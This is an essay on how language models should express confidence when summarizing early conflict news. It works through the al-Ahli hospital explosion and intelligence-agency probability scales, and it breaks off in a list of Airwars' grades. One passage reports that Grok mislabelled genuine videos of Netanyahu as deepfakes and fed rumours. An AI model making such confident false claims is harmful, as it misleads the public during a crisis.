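# How language models should convey confidence when summarizing unfolding conflicts

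## What can be known in the first days of a conflict

When a war starts, people ask language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what is happening. At that point most of the answer is in dispute, including who fired the missile, how many people died and whether a town has changed hands. A model's summary has to convey some level of confidence about each of these. It can go wrong by repeating a government's claim as fact, or by hedging so heavily that readers learn less than they would from the evening news.

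Other professions had to convey confidence about uncertain events before language models did. Intelligence analysts use a fixed set of terms to say how likely their judgments are, while reporters and human rights investigators name their sources and say what they have checked. Machine-learning researchers try to get models to give probabilities that match how often their answers are correct. Some people would prefer that models say very little until the facts are clearer.

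A model's training ends well before the events that people ask about, so to answer questions about today's news, the system around the model first searches for relevant pages, a step called retrieval, and the model then writes an answer from the results. On the first evening of a crisis, the search may find little except copies of one party's statement. Even so, people increasingly turn to chatbots as a first source, according to Brookings (2026), which adds that chatbots may still struggle to keep up with events in real time.

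### Why early accounts go wrong

In the first hours of a conflict, most information comes from the warring parties. Reporters need them because an army knows what it fired and a health ministry has access to the bodies, but each has a strong interest in how events are reported. Independent investigations take days or weeks. Brookings describes a lag between the demand for credible information and its supply, and false material fills the gap.

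Much of the material available in the first days of a conflict is visual. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, some social media users passed off footage from Ukraine, and even from video games, as scenes from the new war, while others made footage with AI. AFP, the French news agency, reported on a satellite image that the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned Iranian daily, posted as proof of "completely destroyed" US radar equipment in Qatar. Researchers found that the image was an AI-altered Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain, with the same row of cars in the same places. The fake drew millions of views. Chatbots can add to the confusion. Grok, the chatbot on X, labelled videos of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fed rumours about his whereabouts.

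Blocked access has a longer-lasting effect, because later investigation may never make up for it. In May 2021 an explosion in Jabalya, Gaza, killed seven civilians. Human Rights Watch (2023) used site visits, video and munition remnants to determine that a misfired Palestinian rocket had caused it. When the organization investigated a much deadlier explosion in Gaza two years later, it had no site access or remnants and could not determine who was responsible.

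Death tolls also change, and a revision does not necessarily mean that anyone lied. In October 2023 Israel said that the Hamas-led attack of 7 October had killed at least 1,400 people, a figure AFP repeated in *US intelligence estimates 100-300 killed in Gaza hospital strike* (Taggart, 2023). By late November the Israeli authorities had lowered their estimate to 1,200, which meant the government had overcounted its own dead by about 200.

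### Confirmed, reported and inferred claims

A claim is *confirmed* when evidence establishes it and someone independent has checked that evidence. A summary that calls a claim confirmed should say who checked the evidence. A claim is *reported* when a named source has made it but nobody independent has checked it. A claim is *inferred* when no source states it and the analyst or the model has drawn it from other claims.

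A model's own inferences are easy to miss because they read like its other claims. Suppose a ministry announces 471 dead and 342 injured, and a model adds that the death toll is probably too high because explosions usually injure more people than they kill. That may be good reasoning, but the reader should know that it is the model's own. If a human rights group has already published the same doubt, the model can attribute it to the group. Similarly, a model that passes on an intelligence agency's conclusion is reporting it, even though the agency inferred it.

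A claim's status can also change within hours. A claim made by only one ministry at nine in the evening may have independent support by midnight, and a claim endorsed by experts may lose its support when better video appears. Both happened after the explosion at al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, which has an unusually full record of dated statements but still no agreed explanation.

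### Al-Ahli: the first three hours

The explosion happened ten days after the Hamas-led attack, at 6:59 p.m. according to Human Rights Watch. It happened in a paved area inside the hospital compound, next to a landscaped area where many civilians had gathered to escape Israeli strikes.

At 8:36 p.m. Gaza time, the *New York Times* live blog quoted a spokeswoman for Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry as saying that an Israeli strike had hit the hospital and killed at least 200 people. Three minutes later the blog carried the response of an Israeli military spokesman, Maj. Nir Dinar: "We're checking." By 9:09 the top headline on the homepage was "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say", and by 9:25 the toll beneath it was at least 500. The homepage did not carry Israel's account, that a misfired Palestinian rocket was the cause, until 11:01. Nieman Lab's *The New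 York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) reconstructs this sequence from the live blog and archived copies of the homepage.

After three hours, one party had made a claim about the cause, no one had yet made a counter-claim, and the reported toll had more than doubled in under an hour. Neither the claim nor the toll had been confirmed. Coverage also included at least one inference about the cause. The BBC correspondent Jon Donnison told viewers that, given the size of the explosion, it was hard to see what else it could be but an Israeli air strike. The BBC later apologized for the speculation.

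### Fidelity and truth

Any summary can be judged separately on *fidelity* (whether it matches its sources) and *truth* (whether the events it describes happened). A summary can quote a ministry perfectly and still repeat a false claim, or misreport its sources and happen to be correct.

The *Times* headline about an Israeli strike accurately reported what Palestinian officials had said and attributed the claim to them. But on 23 October the *Times* published an editors' note conceding that its early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had left readers with "an incorrect impression about what was known". The attribution came at the end of a very large headline that began with "Israeli Strike", and the *Times* did not tell readers that nobody could yet verify the claim.

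Sources disagree about where the figure of 500 deaths came from. JURIST's *Blast at Gaza hospital kills hundreds* (2023) attributes it to the health ministry. The New York Times' *U.S. Cites ‘High Confidence’ That Palestinian Rocket Caused Hospital Blast* (2023) does too, and adds that the ministry later lowered it to 471. The journalist David Zweig traced it to a mistranslation of an Al Jazeera Arabic post that had counted the dead and wounded together. If Zweig is right, the headlines misstated their source, whether or not the figure was accurate.

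### Al-Ahli: the first day and the first week

By 18 October the ministry's count was 471 dead and 342 injured. The World Health Organization posted the same two numbers that day as an "initial assessment", in a message that Fortune (2023) reproduced. Because the numbers are identical, anyone who treated the post as a second source was probably counting the ministry's figures twice.

The Israeli military released aerial video and blamed Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, for a "failed rocket launch which hit the hospital", according to a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. The group called the accusation "false and baseless". The US National Security Council said its current assessment was that "Israel is not responsible for the explosion", ABC 17 News reported. Officials told Al-Monitor (2023) that they held this view with "moderate confidence". President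 Biden, visiting Israel, said the "other team" appeared to have caused the explosion.

By then, two simpler facts had gone from reported to confirmed. NPR (2023) independently verified that videos of the blast showed the hospital. Bellingcat's open-source investigation, *Identifying Possible Crater from Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023), located what appeared to be the impact crater, and Human Rights Watch later measured it.

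The American assessment was only partly independent of the Israeli one. The United States is Israel's ally, and its agencies published little of their evidence and relied heavily on intercepts that Israel had supplied. The claim that a Palestinian rocket was the cause now had the support of a second government, but it was still a reported claim.

Further support came on 19 October, when news agencies saw an unclassified US assessment. Taggart quoted a line that Israel "probably did not bomb" the hospital, while Reuters' Jonathan Landay quoted a firmer one, "We judge that Israel was not responsible." Both reported its estimate of the death toll, at the low end of 100 to 300. A European intelligence source had told AFP that the number was 50. The assessment also mentioned "no impact craters", although Bellingcat had pointed one out the day before.

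French military intelligence said on 20 October that the "most probable hypothesis" was a Palestinian rocket with a charge of about five kilos, according to AFP's *Uncertainty still surrounds Gaza hospital strike* (2023). AP (2023) showed its own video analysis to half a dozen experts, who all thought the most likely explanation was a rocket from Gaza that broke apart. On 23 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told Parliament that the cause was likely "a missile, or part of one" from within Gaza, according to the BBC's *Rishi Sunak says Al-Ahli hospital blast likely caused by missile from Gaza*. Hamas still blamed Israel but produced no remnants of the munition, which Ghazi Hamad, one of its senior leaders, said had "dissolved like salt in the water".

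### Likelihood and analytic confidence

On 24 October US officials updated their position. Understanding the update requires distinguishing *likelihood* from *analytic confidence*, which people conflate in everyday speech. Likelihood is the probability that an event happened or will happen, and analytic confidence is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. The US directive on analytic standards requires analysts to keep the two separate.

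The New York Times reported that the officials now had "high confidence" that a Palestinian rocket had broken up in flight and caused the blast. They still estimated 100 to 300 dead, likely near the low end, but had only "low confidence" in that estimate because there were no independent sources for a count. Unlike "likely," which described the number of dead, "low confidence" described the evidence for that number. A summary that gave the range without the confidence rating would have made a weak estimate look firm.

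Newsrooms even reported the confidence ratings differently. The Washington Post reported high confidence that an Israeli air strike was not the cause, but low confidence that Palestinian fighters had launched the rocket. NBC News reported high confidence that Palestinian militants were responsible and low confidence that Islamic Jihad in particular was. A model that retrieved only one of these stories would have given a different answer depending on which one it retrieved.

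Confidence can also be stated as a number. A source is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true.

### Al-Ahli: what later investigations changed

The best-known piece of evidence was the first to be discredited. An Al Jazeera livestream had shown a projectile exploding in the sky seconds before the blast, and an Israeli spokesman had held up a still from it on CNN and the BBC, saying it showed the rocket that hit the hospital. In late October, the *Times*' visual investigators concluded that the projectile had come from Israel, had exploded about two miles away and was "most likely" not the cause, The Daily Beast reported. CNN reassessed the footage with three more videos and placed the launch near the Israeli town of Nahal Oz. AP also updated its analysis but still considered a misfired Palestinian rocket the most probable cause.

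Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation*, published in February 2024, explains why the projectile could not have caused the hospital blast. The projectile exploded 5 km up and 5.7 km from the hospital. Fragments falling from that height need about 31 seconds to reach the ground, but the hospital blast came only 8 seconds after the projectile exploded.

Without the video, it was still unclear who was responsible. On 26 November 2023 Human Rights Watch attributed the explosion to "an apparent rocket-propelled munition" of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, but it did not determine who had fired it. The organization called a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely". The crater was far too small for one, at about 90 cm long, 60 cm wide and at most 40 cm deep. Human Rights Watch also could not corroborate the toll of 471, and noted that the director of al-Shifa Hospital,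 which received the victims, had put the number closer to 250. Hamas's Bassam Naim expressed more certainty than preliminary information can support when he told the organization that "the preliminary information we have definitively points to Israel's responsibility".

Israel blamed a salvo of seventeen rockets and said that unburned propellant did most of the damage. Forensic Architecture tracked all seventeen and concluded that they had used up their fuel in flight. This is a serious objection to the Israeli account, but it covers only the rockets visible on video, and the group relied on an anonymous expert to interpret the burn times. Human Rights Watch had also said that other fuel at the site, such as petrol or cooking gas, may have fed the fire. The medical testimony conflicts as well. A nurse at al-Shifa said most of the wounded had second- or third-degree burns, while Ghassan Abu-Sittah,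 a surgeon working at al-Ahli that night, later told Forensic Architecture that munition fragments had caused most of the injuries he saw. Forensic Architecture says that what happened "remains inconclusive".

| Claim | Three hours | One day | One week | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion hit the hospital grounds | Reported | Confirmed (NPR) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| An Israeli strike caused it | Reported (health ministry) | Reported; Israel and the US reject it | Reported; France and Britain also point to a rocket from Gaza | Reported; Human Rights Watch finds a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely" |
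| A failed Palestinian rocket caused it | Israel has not yet said so | Reported (Israel) | Reported (Israel, US, France, Britain) | Reported; Forensic Architecture disputes it |
| The Al Jazeera video shows that rocket | Nobody has yet said so | Reported (Israel) | Reported; the *Times* disputes it | Independent checks contradict it (AP, CNN) |
| Number of dead | Reported: 200, then 500 | Reported: 471 | Reported: 471, or 100 to 300 | Reported; no count confirmed |

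Who fired the munition and how many people died are therefore both still in dispute. Several newsrooms publicly revised their first accounts, but Pompilio and Wittes (2023) argued in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected* that governments and international bodies had done far worse than the *Times* and let their early statements stand. A model that searches for the explosion today can retrieve a page from any point in this sequence, including pages with claims that later evidence has overturned.

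## The first view: fixed probability words with a separate confidence rating

The first view is that a language model should follow the rules intelligence agencies have spent decades writing for analysts who work from incomplete evidence. The model would take its probability words from a short fixed list, rate the evidence in a separate sentence, and mark which conclusions are its own. A model that has retrieved a dozen conflicting pages about al-Ahli is in much the same position as an intelligence analyst during a crisis. Both have partial reports, mostly from interested parties, and a reader who wants an answer before the facts are known. But the agencies wrote these rules for trained analysts whose readers are government officials, so applying them to a chatbot with a public audience goes beyond their original purpose.

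### What "serious possibility" meant

*Words of Estimative Probability*, which Sherman Kent published in the CIA's in-house journal in 1964, explains how he came to distrust the usual words for probability. In March 1951 his office issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower.

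Kent then put the same question to the other members of the board that had approved the wording. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. This bothered him more than the official's misreading, because about twenty specialists had reviewed the text and agreed on a phrase that meant different odds to each of them. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered how many of the others had the same defect.

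Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of probability words and their odds. Their first attempt began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, which produced finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second began with the numbers and had only five bands between impossibility and certainty. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They also ruled that analysts should use "possible" only for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, and always without modifiers. "Serious possibility" breaks this rule because the modifier implies odds without specifying them.

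Kent objected just as strongly to words that let a writer avoid responsibility, such as "appears", "suggests" and, worst of all, "reportedly" with nothing after it. Analysts received reports that ranged from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense, so readers couldn't tell from "reportedly" how reliable a given report was. His complaint also applies to a chatbot that writes "Israel reportedly struck a hospital". The reader doesn't learn that the claim came from Gaza's health ministry or how much weight it deserves. Kent wanted writers to give a plain estimate and present it as their own: "Let the judgment be unmistakable and let it be unmistakably ours."

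Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he nicknamed the poets, thought fixed probability words gave language a false precision. They added that many readers are poets too, and will miss distinctions the writer made carefully. Kent admitted they were right about readers, and deplored it. He had also given up trying to get the agencies to adopt an official vocabulary.

A survey in the same issue of the journal gave him some support. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on 41 expressions. Ninety percent of the analysts placed "probably" within ten points of 75%. For "serious possibility", only about half came within ten points of the most common answer. "Reportedly" was one of eight expressions that had no consensus and that at least a fifth of respondents refused to put a number on. Wark acknowledged that people who disliked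 the exercise probably never returned the form, so real agreement may have been lower. But the survey suggests that a fixed list should start from words whose meanings people already share.

### What the US directive requires

Something like Kent's table became binding about half a century later, and only after the intelligence failures over 9/11 and Iraq's supposed weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued its first directive on analytic standards in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015, amended 2022), is better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It sets out seven bands of likelihood, each with two permitted terms, such as "likely" and "probable", and analysts are supposed to stick to one set of terms.

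The table shows the US bands beside Kent's and the British equivalent. The British bands come from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

| Kent's table | US directive | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |
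| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | – |
| – | – | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% |

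An analyst must not put a confidence label, such as "high confidence," in the same sentence as a likelihood. If an analyst writes "We have low confidence that an Israeli strike likely caused the explosion," a reader cannot tell whether the analyst thinks the evidence is thin or a strike is improbable. Two sentences fix this: "An Israeli strike likely caused the explosion. Our confidence in that judgment is low, because only one party has given an account."

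The rule does not guarantee that readers get both a likelihood and a confidence rating. A week after the al-Ahli explosion, US officials told reporters, according to NBC News, "We assess with high confidence that Israel was not responsible." That sentence complies with the rule because it contains no likelihood, but a reader cannot tell whether the officials meant 80% or 99%. On the first morning they had expressed "moderate confidence", which has no number either, and the next day's assessment said "probably", which means 55–80% on the directive's scale. Nobody outside the agencies can therefore work out how far the estimate moved. The directive may not have bound these officials, since a press briefing is not an analytic product. But language models retrieve press briefings, and they should not change "high confidence" to "very likely" without telling the reader.

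Analysts must also distinguish their underlying information, their assumptions, and their judgments. In terms of claim status, a judgment is an inferred claim, but "underlying information" includes both confirmed claims, such as a video that has been independently checked, and reported claims, such as a press release that nobody has checked. A separate standard on describing sources is supposed to make that difference clear. A model that followed only the rule about information and judgments could present confirmed and reported claims as if they were the same.

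When a judgment depends on an assumption, ODNI expects analysts to say how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong, and what evidence would change the judgment. The day after the explosion, the Israeli military's first report, *Gaza Hospital Blast* (IDF, 2023), treated the absence of a crater as a telltale sign that no air strike had occurred. The small crater that Bellingcat located did not support the theory of a large Israeli bomb, but a reader who had learned only "no crater, so no air strike" could reasonably have thought it did. One more sentence in the first report, explaining what craters of different sizes would mean, would have prevented this confusion.

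The duty to explain changes seems well suited to unfolding wars. Each product should make clear whether a judgment is new, unchanged or different from the last one, and what new information or reasoning led to any difference. A daily crisis report has to flag changes but need not repeat that nothing has changed. Chatbots will struggle to do this because an answer usually has no earlier version to compare it with, and the model may not have access to what it wrote for another user an hour ago. It can still compare its sources by date, and write that the health ministry's toll was 500 on the first evening and 471 the next day.

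Finally, under the directive, analysts should present every judgment that would be useful to their readers and not avoid difficult ones "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". On this view, a model that only reports what each side has said avoids the reader's actual question.

Kent accepted that some estimates are impossible. When officials insisted on figures anyway, his office called them "intelligence assumptions for planning" rather than estimates. It once printed a red warning over a table, telling readers not to use the numbers without the cautionary text, in case the two became separated. The same precaution makes sense for a model whose answers people copy into messages one sentence at a time.

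### The British version

The most visible difference in the British yardstick is that it has gaps between its terms. "Unlikely" stops at about 35% and the next term starts at about 40%. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence organization, explained that a continuous scale would create a false impression of accuracy. US bands share their end points, so an estimate of exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British gaps are a sensible reminder that nobody can tell 37% from 38% in a war. But they leave an analyst who estimates 50% without a word for it, because "realistic possibility" ends just below 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%.

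"Realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban, but the British kept it and defined it numerically. A 42% chance is therefore "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and most people would find the first reassuring and the second worrying. NATO's 2016 standard has only five bands, and its "likely" runs from 60% to 90%. A model that draws on all three has to say which scale a word belongs to or translate it into a percentage range.

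Defence Intelligence also used the yardstick's terms publicly, in its regular Twitter updates on Russia's war in Ukraine. Writing for the public is closer to a chatbot's situation than writing a classified briefing is.

PHIA is more specific than ODNI about confidence. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low after assessing the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject, including how fast events are moving. Three hours after the al-Ahli explosion, with one party's account, hardly any analysis and a toll still climbing, all three factors would have supported a "low" rating. A short statement with the rating explains the sources of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. PHIA also notes that the rating can show how susceptible a judgment is to change, which is probably what someone following a war most wants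 to know.

The two scales can make governments look further apart than they are. The New York Times reported Rishi Sunak's "likely" alongside the American "high confidence" that a rocket from Gaza was the cause. If Sunak was using the yardstick, he meant a probability of 55–75%. The Americans were describing their evidence, so a summary that ranked the United States as surer than Britain would be comparing two different quantities.

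Britain's companion document on analytical standards (PHIA, 2025) adds that a judgment should be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a probability word and a timeframe. Applying this test would improve many chatbot answers. For example, "The situation could escalate" gives no probability or date, so no event could prove it wrong.

### The 1976 experiment with percentages

If each word stands for a range of numbers, an agency could print the numbers instead. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) did this in 1976. Senior Pentagon officials had complained for years about vague phrases like "it is believed", and DIA's leaders thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, analysts could too. Marchio (2014) recounts this history in *If the Weatherman Can*, using archives and interviews.

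From January 1976, analysts added two things to selected reports: a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid, and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the source material. Like the first view, this system separated probability from confidence. At the end of the trial, DIA surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages and said these increased their trust in the agency's judgments. They found expressions of uncertainty most useful in current intelligence, the category closest to a news summary. Readers showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters. In July, DIA extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main report series and dropped the letters.

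Only 17% of readers replied, and those who cared about probability were presumably more likely to answer, so the result is weak evidence. Still, it counts against having a model attach a confidence grade to every claim, because the readers who replied wanted the likelihood and did not much want the grade.

The percentages lasted at least until August 1977 and probably survived in some form for another two years. Marchio found no definitive explanation for their disappearance but thought one of the most important reasons was the departure of the officials who had pushed for them. There was little demand elsewhere. In a 1977 study, most of the 97 intelligence producers and consumers interviewed were content with words like "probably", even though they knew that people read them differently. Several analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, who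 wrote such reports at the time, blamed a lack of training and the agency's failure to keep consistent track of which judgments came true. Without those records, nobody could tell whether an analyst's 70% was reliable. Developers could keep such records for a model much more easily than DIA could in 1976, so this reason for abandoning the experiment applies less to models than the worry about hunches does.

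### Is confidence different from likelihood?

Some of the people who are supposed to use fixed probability words have criticized them. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former US analyst, says that only "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments the analyst had written or edited used the directive's framework. The analyst proposed four bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This overstates the precision the directive requires, since "likely" spans 25 points and only the bands at the two ends are narrower than ten. The point about low usage is stronger. Kent also had trouble getting people to keep to fixed words, and asked who was going to tell a general that his handwritten revision broke the rules. A developer can at least put the list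 in a model's instructions, but would have to check that the model follows it.

The deeper criticism concerns the confidence rating. In a 2019 paper that the US government released in June 2024, critics inside the intelligence community argued that confidence levels had caused years of confusion despite repeated guidance. The 2007 directive required confidence levels without defining them. Agencies mostly settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior officials complained when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence, which led to the 2015 rule against it. The critics said that the confusion continued and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

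The definitions that did exist were loose. In one that Marchio reproduced from a text box in US national estimates, high confidence generally indicates high-quality information "and/or" a question that allows a solid judgment. Thin information about an easy question could therefore get the same label as excellent information about a hard one.

The critics also doubted that the two scales measure different things, since the factors that make a judgment probable are largely the ones that make it well supported. In their example of two invented countries, an analyst could sensibly hold with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it would be nonsense to hold with low confidence that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

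They are right about the ends of the scale, but in the middle, the same probability can come with different levels of confidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no amount of research will change that. On the first evening at al-Ahli, someone might also have put the chance of an Israeli strike at 50%, but one good video could have moved that to 90% or 10%. A reader deciding whether to check again in an hour needs to know how easily the estimate could change.

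The paper offered four options and asked its readers to respond to a survey rather than picking one:

- Reinforce the existing system, with clear common definitions and a trial that agencies would be free to abandon if it failed.
- Refine it, by rebuilding a concept that came from statistics and may not suit qualitative analysis.
- Replace it with some other way of conveying uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

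The third option looks better for a language model than for an agency that would have to retrain thousands of staff. The model could drop the label and keep the explanation that should accompany it, such as that only one party has described the cause and no independent observer has reached the site. That is close to Britain's confidence statement without the grade. It also fits what DIA's readers preferred, though 128 officials in 1976 may be a poor guide to the public today.

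### Al-Ahli at three hours, by these rules

Suppose that someone had asked a model about the hospital at 9:50 p.m. Gaza time on 17 October 2023. An answer that followed the US directive, with the percentages added, might have read like this:

> Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry says that an Israeli air strike hit al-Ahli Arab Hospital this evening and killed at least 500 people. At 8:36 the ministry's figure was at least 200, and a civil defence chief has said 300. Israel's military says it is checking. No independent source has confirmed the cause or any of these figures. There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that an Israeli strike was responsible. This estimate is the model's own, because no source has offered one. The main alternative is a Palestinian rocket that fell short, as has happened in Gaza before. Confidence in this estimate is low, because only one party has given an account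 and no pictures of the point of impact are available. The estimate assumes that a munition caused the explosion, and a crater or munition fragments could change it a great deal. The ministry will likely (55–80%) revise its death toll within a day. Confidence in this is moderate, because the figure has already changed once this evening.

The figure of 300 comes from the early tolls that the Australian broadcaster SBS collected. The forecast about the toll deserves no credit, because anyone writing the answer now knows that the ministry's number fell to 471 the next day.

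Readers of this answer are much less likely than readers of that evening's headlines to take an Israeli strike as an established fact. The answer attributes the claim to the ministry and explicitly describes it as unchecked. Under these rules, the BBC correspondent could still have inferred an Israeli strike from the size of the explosion, but he would have had to label it as an inference, say how likely he thought it was and admit how little evidence he had. The answer also contains two estimates that someone could score if investigators ever settle the cause.

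It would also have been easy to update. According to The Forward's hour-by-hour account of the first day, *The shifting narratives of the Gaza hospital bombing* (2023), major outlets carried the Israeli claim of a misfired rocket from about 10 p.m. The IDF dates its official denial to 00:39, after what it called an additional review. A model revising its answer at 10:15 p.m. would have had a second account to report, and would have had to say whether a denial from the accused party changed its estimate. By the next day the Israeli military was claiming that the evidence left "no room for doubt". Under the directive, the model would treat that phrase as a statement of how certain one party claims to be, and would still have to rate the evidence itself.

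The weakest part of the answer is the number in the middle. "Roughly even chance" can mean that there is strong evidence on both sides or that there is almost none. Here it means there is almost none, and only the word "low" indicates this. The pages available at 9:50 contained almost nothing about the cause beyond one ministry's accusation, so the range of 45–55% looks more calculated than it was. The estimate would have come mostly from what the model had learned in training about earlier strikes and misfires. The answer mentions this in only half a sentence, and the reader has no way to check it.

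The directive's seven bands have no term for "we cannot estimate this". Neither did Kent's table, but he reserved the word "possible", without a modifier, for such cases. Under his rule, the model would have written that an Israeli strike and a misfired rocket were both possible, without giving a percentage. That would have been more honest about the evidence, but a reader who had asked who bombed the hospital would have learned very little.

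## The second view: name the source and say what has been checked

People who hold the second view would delete the 45–55% range from the sample answer above. They want a summary of a war to include who made each claim, who has checked it and what evidence is missing. They don't want it to put a probability of its own on a disputed fact, although it can report a named source's published estimate. Reporters and human rights investigators have worked roughly this way for decades, but they can phone a hospital or visit a crater, while a model usually has to rely on checks that other people have published.

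The best argument for this view is that an attributed claim stays true. "Gaza's health ministry says an Israeli strike hit the hospital" was accurate at 8:36 p.m. on 17 October 2023 and is still accurate, whatever caused the explosion. A model can also check the attribution against the ministry's statement on a page it has retrieved, but it has no comparable way to check the cause.

Attribution also lets readers apply what they already know. A reader might trust the ministry on the number of dead but doubt it on who fired, a difference that a single percentage would not show.

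Another reason for chatbots to be cautious is that a popular model may give the same wrong guess to many more people than a correspondent at one outlet would reach. Some of those people will post it, and once "AI puts the chance of an Israeli strike at 70%" is on the web, other models can retrieve it and cite it as a source.

### How newsrooms attribute claims in war

The BBC's editorial guidelines tell journalists to name their sources early in an emergency, particularly when claims conflict. Because first casualty figures are often wrong, journalists should either give the range or report the figure from the most authoritative source and attribute it.

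Coverage of al-Ahli shows this in practice. In an AP list of known facts carried by Sentinel Colorado, one item described video that AP had confirmed came from the hospital. Separate items gave the health ministry's accusation and Israel's denial, so readers could tell that AP vouched for the fire but not for either account of its cause. DW quoted the Israeli military's claim about a failed rocket, then added that nobody could independently verify it and that Islamic Jihad denied it. A New York Times article in the Deccan Herald reported that no death toll had been independently confirmed, but that images and witness accounts made clear it was high. That last clause is useful because it tells readers what the evidence does support.

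A report that names the source of an unverified claim should also say that the claim is unverified, as the *Times* conceded in its editors' note. In the note, which Nieman Lab reproduced in full, the *Times* applied this criticism to its headline, news alert and social media posts, which many people see without opening the article. A chatbot's first sentence plays the same role, so someone who reads only that sentence should still learn that nobody has checked the claim.

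### The NATO code

Intelligence analysts in NATO countries grade incoming reports with a letter and a number. The system is called the Admiralty code, after the British naval intelligence staff who used it in the Second World War.

The analyst first grades the source's track record with a letter. A means completely reliable, B usually reliable, C fairly reliable, D not usually reliable, E unreliable, and F that the analyst cannot judge. The analyst then grades the information separately with a number. The number 1 means that other sources confirm it, 2 that it is probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful, 5 improbable, and 6 that the analyst cannot judge. A trusted source's report might get A5 if it conflicts with everything else known, and a known liar's tip might get E1 if other sources confirm it.

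F and 6 mean there is no basis for a judgment, though they are easy to misread as the worst grades. A model should likewise distinguish a Telegram channel that appeared this morning, which is an F because it has no record, from one that has repeatedly posted fabricated videos, which is an E.

The two grades are supposed to be independent, but users struggle to rate them separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace, who studied the code for the US Army in 1968, found that most ratings used matching grades, such as A with 1 or B with 2. The officers were probably recording one overall impression twice. When Michael Samet asked Army intelligence officers in 1975 what probabilities the grades implied, their answers varied widely. Kent had found the same variation with "serious possibility", and replacing words with letters and digits did not remove it.

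The code also gives each source a single letter, although a source's reliability can vary by subject. Gaza's health ministry, for example, might deserve a B for counting bodies and an F for identifying munitions.

Only a credibility grade of 1 corresponds to a confirmed claim, and only when the other sources are independent. Grades 2 to 6 are reported claims with an estimate attached. "Probably true" is a verbal probability, so a model that used the whole code would bring back the judgments that the second view leaves out. The code doesn't cover inferred claims, because analysts use it to grade the reports they receive, not the conclusions they draw.

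### What Directive 206 requires

US analysts must also follow Directive 206, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2015 *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Analysts describe their sources in three steps, using words rather than grades.

- Whenever the text cites a source or a judgment depends on one, the analyst adds a numbered endnote. It should point to the most original source available, so an analyst who reads the ministry's toll in a newspaper should look for the ministry's own statement.
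- The analyst describes what affects the source's quality, such as its access to the events, its motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deliberate deception. If the text names the source, the description should appear there too and not only in the endnote.
- ODNI strongly encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and where they corroborate or contradict each other.

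The directive does not label claims as confirmed or reported, but a good description of the source lets the reader tell which they are. For example, "A ministry spokeswoman, who gave no evidence for the cause" shows that the claim is only reported. The directive handles inferred claims better than the NATO code does, because each judgment comes with references to its sources. A chatbot could do the same by linking its inference about a death toll to the casualty figures it used.

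Two of the rules for unusual cases suit a fast-moving war. Analysts who cite something that may change, such as an internet post, must keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis they can issue a report without full sourcing, but they have to reissue it with the sources within 30 days. A chatbot's user will rarely come back for a later version, so the model has to give the sources in its first answer.

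Agencies remove the sourcing information before they release a report to the public. That may be unavoidable when the sources are secret, but it leaves readers unable to judge the conclusions. A model that works from public web pages can't justify omitting its sources on the grounds of secrecy.

### Airwars' grades for civilian harm

Airwars, a British organization that records civilian casualties, grades public allegations instead of secret reports. Airwars' *Methodology* sets out five main grades:

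- *Confirmed*: a particular belligerent has accepted responsibility for the harm.
- *Fair*: two or more credible sources report the harm, and a belligerent was probably or certainly active nearby.
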